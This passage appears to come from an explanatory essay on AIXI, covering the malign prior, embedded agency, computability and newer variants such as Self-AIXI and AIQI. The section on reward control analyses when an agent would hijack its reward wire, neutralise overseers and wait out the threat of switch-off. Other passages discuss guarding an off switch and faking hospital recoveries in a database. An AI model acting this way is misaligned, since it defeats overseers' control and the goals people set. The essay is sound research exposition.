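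Reading Wikipedia wouldn't expose the deception, because the inhabitants would have predicted all of it correctly.

One reply is that the inhabitants of the simulated world couldn't control its output even if they wanted to, because the program writes it on a separate tape that they can't see. Suppose that 80 instructions govern this tape, and each can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are $3^{80}$ combinations, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which is real. Defenders of the argument answer that the direct program also needs a rule for extracting its output, and that a rule for reading one particular disk on Earth is very long. The inhabitants can put their message in many conspicuous places at once, such as patterns of star-sized clumps of matter. If one rule in $2^{600}$ reads from such places and one in $2^{1000}$ reads from the disk, the inhabitants have an advantage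 of 400 bits. These figures are only illustrations, and the dispute depends on the true ones.

Xu considers several other objections. A program that predicts correctly and later makes deliberately wrong predictions seems longer than one that always predicts correctly, but the switch doesn't have to be written into the program, since it follows from what the inhabitants want. The influence of different worlds might cancel out, unless one simple world outweighs the rest. The simulations might also use more resources than the inhabitants could hope to gain. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to manipulate it without having the computing power to use it. One reply in the same discussion is that this may be possible, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

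In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi argues that a more general version of the argument can be made without relying on Solomonoff induction. If he is right, the worry isn't specific to AIXI.

Cole Wyeth, once sceptical of Christiano's argument, takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), which quotes a comparison by Wei Dai. Dai assumes that our world and the simulators' world have the same laws of physics. Each program then consists of the laws, some initial conditions and a pointer to the place where the observations occur. The simulators' technology adds nothing to the length of their program, because it develops from the initial conditions. Dai imagines a trillion simulations of our planet, each with about the same weight as the original, which would make the original very improbable.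 But if a pointer has to pick out one simulation among a trillion, it needs about 40 more bits than a pointer to the whole group. The number of simulations may then matter less than it seems to, because a trillion times $2^{-40}$ is slightly less than one.

According to Wyeth, the simulators' world would need to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain beings who care very much about influencing other universes. The threat should also fade with time, because every important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis that simulators are about to interfere. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

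The log-loss bound also limits how often such beings could deceive AIXI. If an honest program still has a thousandth of the weight after Wikipedia, AIXI's total log loss on all later observations can exceed that program's by at most about ten bits. That allows for one serious deception, in which AIXI gives the truth a probability of about one in a thousand. Once AIXI observed the truth, the dishonest programs would lose nearly all their weight. Ten bits is a negligible loss for a predictor of text, but an agent might already have done something irreversible based on the false prediction.

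## The assumption that the agent stands outside its world

AIXI and its environment only exchange symbols, so no event in the environment can change how the agent chooses its next action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. A real machine would be part of its world, like Emmy, an imaginary agent in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) who is made of the same pieces as everything around her.

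AIXI's separation from the world follows from its mathematics. It considers only computable hypotheses, but its own choices are uncomputable, so no hypothesis can contain an exact copy of AIXI. AIXItl, a computable version with limited resources, has the same limitation. It considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Running all of them takes roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, so none of the programs has enough time to simulate AIXItl itself.

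AIXI can still learn about the computer it runs on. For any finite record of that computer's behavior, there is a program that fits it, and that program could describe the case, the power supply and even the chips in detail. But none of AIXI's hypotheses can represent its next choice as depending on those chips.

### The falling anvil

The standard example is a robot with AIXI's computer in its chest and an anvil hanging above it on a rope, which the robot can cut. A person in the robot's place would expect the falling anvil to kill them. AIXI instead predicts what percepts would follow, using programs that go on accepting actions after the anvil hits, as if the agent were still there to choose them.

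Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle, and three groups of programs fit its history. In the simplest group, the percepts continue much as before after the anvil hits. In the second, the reward rises permanently to 1, and in the third, the output stops. The second and third groups each need 20 more bits, so each has about a millionth of the simplest group's weight. Their effects cancel out, because one would add 0.5 to the reward and the other would subtract 0.5. AIXI is then indifferent to the anvil, but a bonus of 0.001 per cycle would be enough to make it cut the rope.

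AIXI can avoid death if it expects it, because in its equation a program that stops before the end of the lifetime contributes no reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 earns 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 1/2, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so an agent that knows the odds chooses action 1.

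If every possible reward is negative, the zero that comes with death is the best outcome available, and earlier work that Wyeth and Hutter cite found that such agents are suicidal. The Wikipedia set-up has a milder form of this problem if the reward during reading is always 0, because an agent that expects 0 in every cycle loses nothing by trying the anvil.

### Whether AIXI could learn to protect itself

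In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Rob Bensinger argues that AIXI would never strongly expect its percepts to end. Its history contains only percepts, and for any program that predicts an end, there is a shorter one that prints the same history and then keeps producing percepts. He compares the end of all percepts to seeing the word "pineapple" after a lifetime of seeing only numbers.

This argument is convincing for programs that generate percepts directly, but less so for programs that simulate a world. Such a program needs a rule for extracting percepts, such as "output the next signal on this camera cable". Once the anvil has crushed the cable, a rule that waits for the next signal will wait forever, so the program predicts the end of percepts without any extra bits. A rule that copies whatever is at the cable's location would output noise instead. A preference for short programs doesn't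 settle which rule AIXI would favor, and Bensinger doesn't prove that it favors the wrong one.

In a comment on his post, itaibn0 describes a case where AIXI could learn about destruction gradually. The agent runs on several machines that share data, each in a different city. Whenever someone destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. It could plausibly infer what would happen if it lost them all.

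In *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* (2014), Stuart Armstrong proposes teaching AIXI caution through rewards. A human lowers the reward whenever something dangerous approaches the machine, until AIXI becomes good at keeping danger away. The human could also reward it for looking after a repair robot. AIXI would still have no concept of itself, but it would behave as if it wanted to survive. Armstrong also points out that if an off switch disables AIXI for an hour, AIXI could understand it as a button that makes the universe jump forward by an hour. It would have reason to guard the button, since it would lose an hour of influence whenever someone pressed it.

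Bensinger's dialogue had already raised three objections to training of this kind. The agent learns what its trainers consider dangerous, so it may ignore a hazard that they would overlook. Small punishments near a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, so a good Bayesian might jump off to investigate. And the agent may notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, then test the cliff when nobody is watching. Armstrong concedes that his method might need a trainer of "unfeasibly large intelligence". But he concludes only that unqualified claims about what AIXI would never do are wrong, and the objections don't refute that.

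One parent replied to Bensinger that their children would have had this kind of accident without constant precautions. Bensinger agreed that an agent needs suitable data as well as the right design, and added that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could start with no concept of death and eventually form one.

In 2024, Cole Wyeth proposed a way for AIXI to learn that the world can affect its hardware. The usual definition of AIXI leaves open how it should treat past actions that it wouldn't have chosen. It could accept them as they stand, but Wyeth's version recalculates what it would have done and assumes that it did that. Suppose AIXI controls a robot, and engineers disturb its chips with a magnet so that the robot's arm moves the wrong way. AIXI sees the arm through its camera, and the only programs that fit what it sees are those in which something in the world can alter its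 actions. After enough harmless tampering, these programs describe how the hardware works, and they imply that an anvil dropped on it would alter AIXI's actions permanently.

Wyeth also proved a supporting theorem that if a computable process corrupts the agent's actions, his version produces every sequence of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI in an environment that includes the corruption. So it handles the corruption as well as AIXI handles any other feature of an environment. The theorem doesn't show that the agent will avoid every anvil, since the engineers must first do the tampering, and an approximation of the agent might mistake its own earlier errors for corruption. Wyeth later wrote a defence of AIXI, which he initially presented as a rebuttal of nearly all criticisms. He then called that a drastic overstatement and accepted that many of the criticisms are roughly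 correct but not formal enough.

### What Wikipedia could teach AIXI about its own machine

Wikipedia has articles on processors, memory chips and power cuts. Once the trainers connect the robot's camera, a program that fits the data so far and already models computers could predict that an anvil would smash the camera and disable the motors. This would spare the agent many dangerous experiments.

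Wikipedia's articles describe computers, but they wouldn't show AIXI that its own choices come from one. Wyeth suspects that even his modified agent couldn't infer this from the existence of computers alone, and would have to observe changes in its own performance. Reading doesn't provide such observations. The trainers tamper with AIXI when they override its actions with idle signals, but this doesn't change its percepts, because the next byte of text is the same whatever the agent does. Wikipedia also describes many deaths, but AIXI always receives another byte, so its own history contains no example of its percepts ending.

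In 2011, Paul Christiano argued that an AIXI that understood physics might conclude that the computer in front of it already determines everything the robot it controls does. Its own actions would then seem to have no effect, and it might behave erratically. Wyeth replies that the environment's program receives the actions as input, so using them is simpler than simulating a computer that produces them. He adds that hypotheses in which actions don't matter should cancel out when the agent compares its options. This second reply holds if the remaining hypotheses are sensible, but Christiano's worry was that they would be strange.

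### Hypotheses that include the agent

The most direct way to remove this assumption is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and predict all of it with Solomonoff induction. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent Joint AIXI and show that it can fail in a trivial environment that returns each action unchanged as the next percept. For some incomputable sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the percept will match. Rescaling its probabilities so that they sum to one fixes the problem in deterministic environments. Nobody knows whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

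Reflective oracles are a more thorough repair. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than $p$?", where the program may consult the same oracle. A program could ask which of its own two outputs is more likely and then produce the other, so any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering such a question at random. If it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program also outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability, so neither output is more likely.

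*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can approach its answers by revising guesses but can never confirm that it has finished. The paper used such oracles to solve the grain of truth problem, which concerns agents that learn to predict each other. A Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn another agent's policy only if its prior gives that policy some weight, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Two ordinary AIXIs fail this condition because neither is among the other's hypotheses.

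Small sets of policies can satisfy the condition, but adding a single policy can make them fail it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players consider only policies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to such an opponent is another policy of this kind. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set. Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a set that contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over the set.

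If all the agents use Thompson sampling, they come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Bayes-optimal agents may not do so in an unknown environment, because they explore too little. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues report that the 2016 paper didn't fully prove a solution to the original problem of Bayesian players in a known repeated game, and supply the proof. An equilibrium may still be a bad outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that two such agents may not end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium.

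*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) also removes the boundary from the agent's hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that produces the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent has to learn about itself by watching what it does. If its prior gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth. The paper proves that groups of such agents approach an equilibrium in which each does what is best given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its behavior correlates with the others'. It then uses reflective oracles to build a prior that covers all computable universes and gives some weight to the true one.

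Beliefs of this kind can change what an agent does. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent will defect, since it gets 2 more points by defecting if the copy cooperates and 1 more if the copy defects. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence about the copy's. If it expects the copy to match it with probability $q$, its expected score is $3q$ for cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ for defecting, so it cooperates when $q$ is above 5/7. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is rational, and under the framework it is.

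This framework helps with the anvil problem because a universe can include how damage affects the agent's later behavior. But training on Wikipedia would cause a new problem, because a billion recorded idle signals would be strong evidence that the agent always idles. Self-AIXI, a related agent from 2023, plans one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own behavior for the rest. It would probably assign little value to starting a task of many steps, because it would predict that it would stop after the first.

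These agents still have unlimited computing power, unlike anything that is part of its own world. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as the serious limitation of the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, since it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead model the agent as a finite pattern inside a simulated world such as the Game of Life. They prove that the agent's capacity always limits it, however large it is. Such an agent is closer to a real machine, but it lacks the unlimited search through programs on which the claim about AIXI depends.

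### Control of the reward

Although AIXI can't represent its own chips as the source of its choices, it can represent the source of its reward, because the trainer, the button and the wire from the button to the machine are all in the environment. Bensinger expects an AIXI with enough data to take over the button and neutralise anyone who might stop it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) also predicts that AIXI would eventually hijack its reward, and proposes a different agent, BoMAI, to avoid this. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that advanced agents of this type would intervene in their reward. Wyeth and Hutter say this arguably implies that AIXI would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

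Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 0.6 per cycle for doing its job, and its history fits two hypotheses. Under the first, the reward depends on the trainer's approval, and tampering can't change it. Under the second, the reward is whatever voltage arrives on the wire. Tampering takes ten cycles without reward. If it works, AIXI gets 1 in every later cycle, and if it fails, AIXI goes back to its job. With a discount factor of 0.99, tampering has the higher expected reward if AIXI gives the voltage hypothesis a probability above about 16%. With a factor of 0.999, the threshold falls to about 1.5%.

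The trainers could switch the machine off after a failed attempt to tamper. If AIXI expects this to end its rewards, the threshold at a discount factor of 0.99 rises to about 66%. That would deter a hasty attempt, but a capable agent could wait until it was more confident. Reading Wikipedia would probably help it tamper, because the articles explain how wires, sensors and computers work.

The other 2025 paper by Wyeth and Hutter, *Value Under Ignorance*, removes the need for a reward signal by letting the designer choose a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history of actions and percepts. It proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Some hypotheses stop making predictions, so the designer must also decide how to value an unfinished history. One option is to treat the stop as death and give the shortened history its own value. The other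 is to treat it as ignorance about what comes next and, in effect, assume the worst. For ordinary discounted rewards, the second option gives AIXI's usual values.

If a utility function rewarded the agent for what its camera shows instead of for a number on a wire, the agent could tamper with the camera. A commenter on Bensinger's post, jimrandomh, argues that any goal defined on a sensory channel has this flaw, and that goals should refer to a model of the world instead. Another commenter replies that perception is the agent's only source of information. The 2025 paper allows more kinds of goals but doesn't solve this problem, because its utility functions still depend only on actions and percepts.

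### Acting in a world that contains the machine

The strongest reading of the claim about Wikipedia is that AIXI would act better than people. How much AIXI's assumption that it stands outside its world weakens this claim depends on the task. If AIXI sends chess moves from a guarded building and can't reach the device that scores them, the assumption does it almost no harm. In a war, though, the enemy could bomb its computer. A human commander knows this from the start, while AIXI would first need something like Armstrong's training or Wyeth's tampering, and Wikipedia provides neither.

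Even a safe machine might not do what its owners wanted. Suppose a hospital rewards AIXI for every recovery recorded in its database. AIXI could outperform any doctor at earning this reward by editing the database, without curing a single patient. That would be superhuman by AIXI's own measure, but it isn't what people usually mean when they say AIXI could cure a disease.

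## How far AIXI is from anything a computer can run

Computing even one of AIXI's predictions exactly requires finding out which of infinitely many programs will ever print a certain text, and no algorithm can do this in general, however fast the computer. Researchers have designed computable and nearly computable versions of AIXI, but the ones with strong guarantees either never signal that they have finished or need an impractical amount of computation. We can therefore learn little about real machines from a theorem about AIXI unless something computable can come close to AIXI.

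### Why the halting problem blocks exact prediction

Calculating $M(x)$ means adding up the weights of all programs that print $x$. A computer can start by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight to the total when it finishes printing $x$. The total rises toward $M(x)$. But at any moment, some of the programs still running will later print $x$ and others never will. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem), and the same reasoning applies to whether a program will ever print $x$.

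Predictions are even harder to approximate, because a prediction is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose that after an hour, the programs that have printed $x$ followed by a 1 have a total weight of 0.004, and those that have printed $x$ followed by a 0 have a total weight of 0.001. The computer estimates the probability of a 1 as 80%. Then a slow 6-bit program, with a weight of 1/64, prints $x$ followed by a 0, and the estimate drops to 19%.

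For Wikipedia, the number of unfinished programs is enormous. If the shortest known program that prints enwik9 is a billion bits long, there are about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ shorter ones. Any of them that is still running might eventually print the file and outweigh everything found so far.

No algorithm, however clever, can compute $M$. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof based on a sequence like Putnam's, in which each bit is the one that is less likely under $M$. $M$ assigns each of these bits a probability of at most 1/2, so it assigns the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. If an algorithm could compute $M$, a program could use it to print the sequence. If that program were 1,000 bits long, then by the definition of $M$, every beginning of the sequence would have a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$.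 This contradicts the upper limit of $2^{-t}$ once $t$ is greater than 1,000.

### Levels of incomputability

Mathematicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank quantities by how incomputable they are. A program can calculate a computable quantity, at level $\Delta_1$, to any accuracy and then stop. It can approach a quantity at level $\Sigma_1$ from below. It can also approach a limit-computable quantity, at level $\Delta_2$, but its approximations may move both up and down before they settle. No ordinary computer can approach anything above $\Delta_2$. Approaching a quantity at $\Delta_3$ takes a computer with an oracle that solves the halting problem, and $\Delta_4$ takes an even stronger oracle.

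In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how far AIXI is from being computable. An $\varepsilon$-optimal version of AIXI always has an expected reward within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

| Quantity | Level | Can an ordinary computer approach it? |
|---|---|---|
| $M(x)$ | $\Sigma_1$ | Yes, from below |
| $M$'s prediction of the next symbol | $\Delta_2$ | Yes, with revisions both ways |
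| Exact AIXI, fixed lifetime | $\Delta_3$ or lower | No method known |
| $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI, fixed lifetime | $\Delta_2$ | Yes |
| Exact AIXI, unlimited lifetime, original definition | $\Delta_4$ or lower | Not for some reference machines |
| $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI, unlimited lifetime, original definition | $\Delta_3$ or lower | Not for some reference machines |
| $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI, unlimited lifetime, revised definition | $\Delta_2$ | Yes |

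Leike and Hutter's main negative result is that AIXI isn't limit computable, and they trace this to two causes, one of which is ties between actions. Suppose that actions A and B both have an expected reward of 0.7. The computer's estimates for both approach 0.7, but the higher estimate may keep switching between A and B forever. A rule to choose A in a tie doesn't help, because the computer can never establish that the values are exactly equal. An $\varepsilon$-optimal agent avoids the problem, since either action is good enough. The margin $\varepsilon$ can also shrink towards zero over time, so the agent gives up very little.

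The other cause is that the original definition of AIXI with an unlimited lifetime counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose that one action earns 1 and then ends the interaction, while another earns 0.01 and is followed by zeros forever. The original agent takes the 0.01. To choose this way in general, it must determine which futures go on forever, which is harder than determining whether a program stops. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts all rewards received before the interaction ends. Under this definition, the agent takes the 1, and its $\varepsilon$-optimal version is limit computable.

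The summary "AIXI is not limit computable" is broader than what the proofs establish. They rule out limit computability only for the original agent with an unlimited lifetime, and only on certain reference machines. They show that the fixed-lifetime agent in Hutter's equation is incomputable and lies no higher than $\Delta_3$, but they don't determine whether it is limit computable.

No version of exact AIXI is computable, on any reference machine. The proof uses an environment that gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after it does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so AIXI would give it some weight, say one in a thousand. After enough zeros, AIXI would expect less than a thousandth of the maximum reward from continuing as before. Doing something else would then have a higher expected reward, so AIXI would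 choose a different action from the one it chooses, which is a contradiction.

### Why limit computability isn't enough

Someone can stop a limit computation at any time and use its current answer, but they cannot tell from the computation when that answer has become reliable. If they could, the quantity would be computable.

No one can calculate how long to wait before concluding that a program will never stop, either. Among Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols, the slowest one that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps, as an online collaboration proved in 2024. With six states, the longest known run that stops has too many steps to write out in decimal digits. No computable formula gives an upper limit for machines of every size. Leike and Hutter also construct a reference machine for which any version of AIXI within 1/9 of the best value would have to solve the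 halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

### AIXItl

Hutter outlined AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXItl searches through policies directly. In each cycle, a candidate policy reads the history and outputs an action together with a rating, which is its estimate of the reward it will earn. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives the procedure:

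1. Go through every string up to a chosen length $l_P$, and keep those that are valid proofs that some candidate never overstates its expected reward under AIXI's mixture.
2. Discard every candidate longer than $l$ bits.
3. Cut off each remaining candidate after $t$ steps per cycle. A candidate that hasn't answered by then gets a rating of zero.
4. In each cycle, run all the candidates on the history and take the action of the one with the highest rating.

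Without the proofs, a useless program that always gave itself the maximum rating would win every time. But requiring them also limits what AIXItl can achieve. It is guaranteed to do at least as well, as measured by the ratings, as any candidate within the limits that has a short enough proof. A policy that would earn 0.9 but has a proof for only 0.3 loses to one that would earn 0.5 and has a proof for 0.4. A good policy with no short proof is excluded.

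The search for proofs takes about $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps before the first cycle, and each cycle then takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. If $l$ is 1,000 bits, or about one sentence of English text, there are about $10^{301}$ programs to run. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at the theoretical maximum speed known as Bremermann's limit, could perform fewer than $10^{93}$ steps in the present age of the universe. If $l$ is one megabyte, the size of the learning program in the earlier enwik9 example, the number of programs has about 2.4 million digits.

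### Searching short, fast programs first

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search that needs less computation, for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of $l$ bits a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the computing time. If that program solves the problem in $t$ steps, the search finishes after about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. For a program that needs a million steps, this comes to about $10^{12}$ steps if the program is 20 bits long, which is manageable, and about $10^{36}$ if it is 100 bits long.

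This looks like AIXItl's running time, but $l$ is the length of the program that succeeds rather than a limit chosen in advance. Levin search also needs no proofs, because the computer can check each answer. For example, it could easily check whether a program has printed enwik9. But if the shortest such program is about a billion bits long, the search is hopeless. An agent also usually has no simple way to check whether an action was the best one available.

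Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes an algorithm that avoids the factor of $2^l$ for problems that already have a slow solution. The algorithm searches for proofs that other programs always give the same answers as the slow one in less time, and runs the fastest it has found. The time spent searching for proofs doesn't grow with the size of the input, but it is still far too long in practice. The algorithm also can't speed up exact AIXI, because no program computes exact AIXI, even slowly.

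A speed prior builds the preference for fast programs into the starting probabilities. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. In a simple version, a program of $l$ bits that takes $t$ steps to print a text has the weight

$$\frac{2^{-l}}{t}$$

so doubling a program's running time costs it as much weight as adding one bit to its length. This makes the probabilities computable. After a computer has run every program for $T$ steps, the unfinished ones have a combined weight of at most $1/T$, so it knows how far off its total could be. Unfortunately, a long text has a tiny probability. If the best known program for enwik9 is a billion bits long, this rule allows the computer to stop only after more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

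A speed prior also loses some of AIXI's ability to find slow explanations, though often less than one might expect. In the earlier example, a text gives the product of two 1,000-bit primes before the primes themselves. Trying every divisor takes roughly $2^{1000}$ steps, so the penalty is about 1,000 bits, which cancels out what factoring saves on the first product. But a second product only doubles the total running time, which adds one bit to the penalty, while factoring it saves nearly 1,000 bits.

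The loss is serious for a program whose total running time doubles with each new bit of a sequence. Its weight halves with each bit, so it has no advantage over the hypothesis that the sequence is a series of coin tosses, even if its predictions are perfect.

A speed prior could change what AIXI would infer from Wikipedia. If a program could simulate the universe up to the first encyclopedia in $10^{120}$ steps, the prior would penalize it by only about 400 bits. But if the time doubles with every particle, as it does in the most direct ways of simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer, the penalty is at least one bit per particle. The program would then get negligible weight compared with one that models only the text. Genewein and colleagues mention speed priors as a way to make AIXI computable, but say these versions remain impractical.

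### Could a short program predict almost everything?

Solomonoff induction has a very short definition, but no computable method is both nearly as short and nearly as general, if "general" means being able to learn every sequence up to some high complexity. Legg proved this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) for predictors that guess each next bit, counting a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

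For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. A program that prints this sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of at least about $n$. No one-megabyte predictor, for example, can learn every sequence that a two-megabyte program can generate. This result, Legg's theorem, holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

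Predictors of about $n$ bits that learn all these sequences exist. Nearly all of each predictor's length is used to store one number, the count of programs up to $n$ bits that keep producing output forever. The predictor runs all the programs until that many have printed enough symbols, and then it can stop running the others. No algorithm can calculate this number for every $n$, because that would solve the halting problem.

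However, the sequences that defeat short predictors are extremely hard to compute. Legg also proved that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose first $n$ bits some program can print in fewer than $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large. By the thousandth bit, that allows about $10^{301}$ steps. It is hard to think of a process behind an encyclopedia that would need more. The existence of sequences that defeat short predictors therefore doesn't rule out a short program that learns everything people care about.

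Legg's short predictor is not practical. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, which comes to about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps after only 50 bits. The real difficulty is speed, which his complexity theorem doesn't account for.

Legg proved one more limit, related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Once $n$ is large enough, a given formal system cannot prove that any specific predictor learns all sequences up to complexity $n$. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor, which would make the predictor less complex than one that learns all these sequences must be. Legg estimated that the limit applies from an $n$ of around 1,000 bits. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. In his 2008 thesis, Legg called the practical methods derived from the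 theory up to then "a mere shadow" of it.

### Replacing the planning

Even with a perfect predictor, AIXI would have to compare all its possible plans. In the earlier example, two actions, four percepts and ten cycles gave over a billion possible futures. Two newer designs replace this search with learning.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, which keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a second mixture over policies to predict the agent's own actions. For each possible action, the agent estimates the reward that would follow if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, and the policy mixture learns from that choice. The agent's behavior improves over time, so it comes to predict better behavior from itself.

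For example, suppose action A earns 1 if the agent follows it up correctly and 0 if not, while action B always earns 0.5. AIXI chooses A because it plans the correct follow-up. Self-AIXI chooses A only if it predicts a probability above one half that it will follow up correctly. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI doesn't have to find the best action at every future step, but it still has to compute the average reward over all the futures it might cause.

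Catt and colleagues proved that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero, with both values measured under the universal mixture. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI doesn't fall much further short of the best value after actions it wouldn't normally take. They call this assumption plausible but don't prove it. They also showed that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally in classes of environments where this is possible, but only under an additional condition on its model of itself, and they hadn't found an interesting class that meets it. If the hypotheses include all computable environments and policies, the mixture over environments and the mixture over policies are both incomputable.

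AIQI, which Yegon Kim and Juho Lee introduced in *A Model-Free Universal AI* in February 2026, goes further and predicts only its own return. This is the discounted total of its rewards over the next $H$ cycles, rounded to one of a fixed number of values. At intervals of at least $H$ cycles, once the last return is complete, AIQI inserts it into its history. A mixture like Solomonoff's then predicts the next return for each available action. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability it takes a random one.

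Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best value attainable from its current position and stays there. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do this for small margins in all computable environments. Kim and Lee also used their method to prove a similar result for Self-AIXI without the unproven assumptions made in the 2023 paper.

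AIQI does better because it never stops exploring, but exploring is dangerous in a world with traps. If one of two actions is always fatal and the agent acts at random in 1% of cycles, it survives about 200 cycles on average. The proof also requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its returns. Because those returns depend on AIQI's own policy, Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to meet this condition, so AIQI still has an incomputable part.

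AIQI would also be a poor candidate for the claim about Wikipedia. If every reward is zero while it reads, every return is zero, and a hypothesis that always predicts zero is always correct. The text stays in AIQI's history, but none of its hypotheses has to predict the text, so reading a billion bytes of English would not make AIQI favor hypotheses that model English. Self-AIXI would learn as much about the text as AIXI does, because it has the same mixture over environments.

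### From an upper bound to attainable progress

In their June 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence. They suggest studying superintelligence both by extrapolating from current systems and by working down from the theoretical limit. They say computable systems can approach AIXI's top score on the Legg-Hutter measure.

In principle, a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to this bound. Consider an agent with two actions, four percepts and a discount factor of 0.9, for which the first 29 cycles carry about 95% of the total weight. A table of AIXI's choices for every possible history of those cycles would have about $10^{17}$ entries, and a simple program that looked up its actions there would score within 0.05 of AIXI. But nobody can fill in the table, and a table for an agent that first reads a billion bytes would be far too large to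 store.

The bound doesn't show how much progress is attainable, because compute grows too slowly to make searching through all long programs feasible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each tenfold increase lets a search through all programs of a given length handle programs 3.3 bits longer. If computers could run all 40-bit programs today, they would need almost 290 years to reach 1,000-bit programs and about 2.4 million years to reach one-megabyte programs, even if growth never slowed.

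Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence, and that giving brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain. They attribute advances to more efficient search, with better starting assumptions and useful shortcuts. AIXI's definition does not specify those assumptions or shortcuts. Hutter made a similar point in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* about finding the shortest route through a set of towns. An ideal agent solves this problem immediately by checking every route internally, but he wrote that this contributes nothing to a solution without an efficient approximation.

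The bound also requires a fair comparison. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data. A language model trained on much more text than Wikipedia therefore isn't a fair rival for an AIXI trained only on Wikipedia. Even with the same data, a specialized system may do better on a particular set of tests, so AIXI's top score doesn't guarantee a win on any specific exam. AIXI is certain to win only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks.

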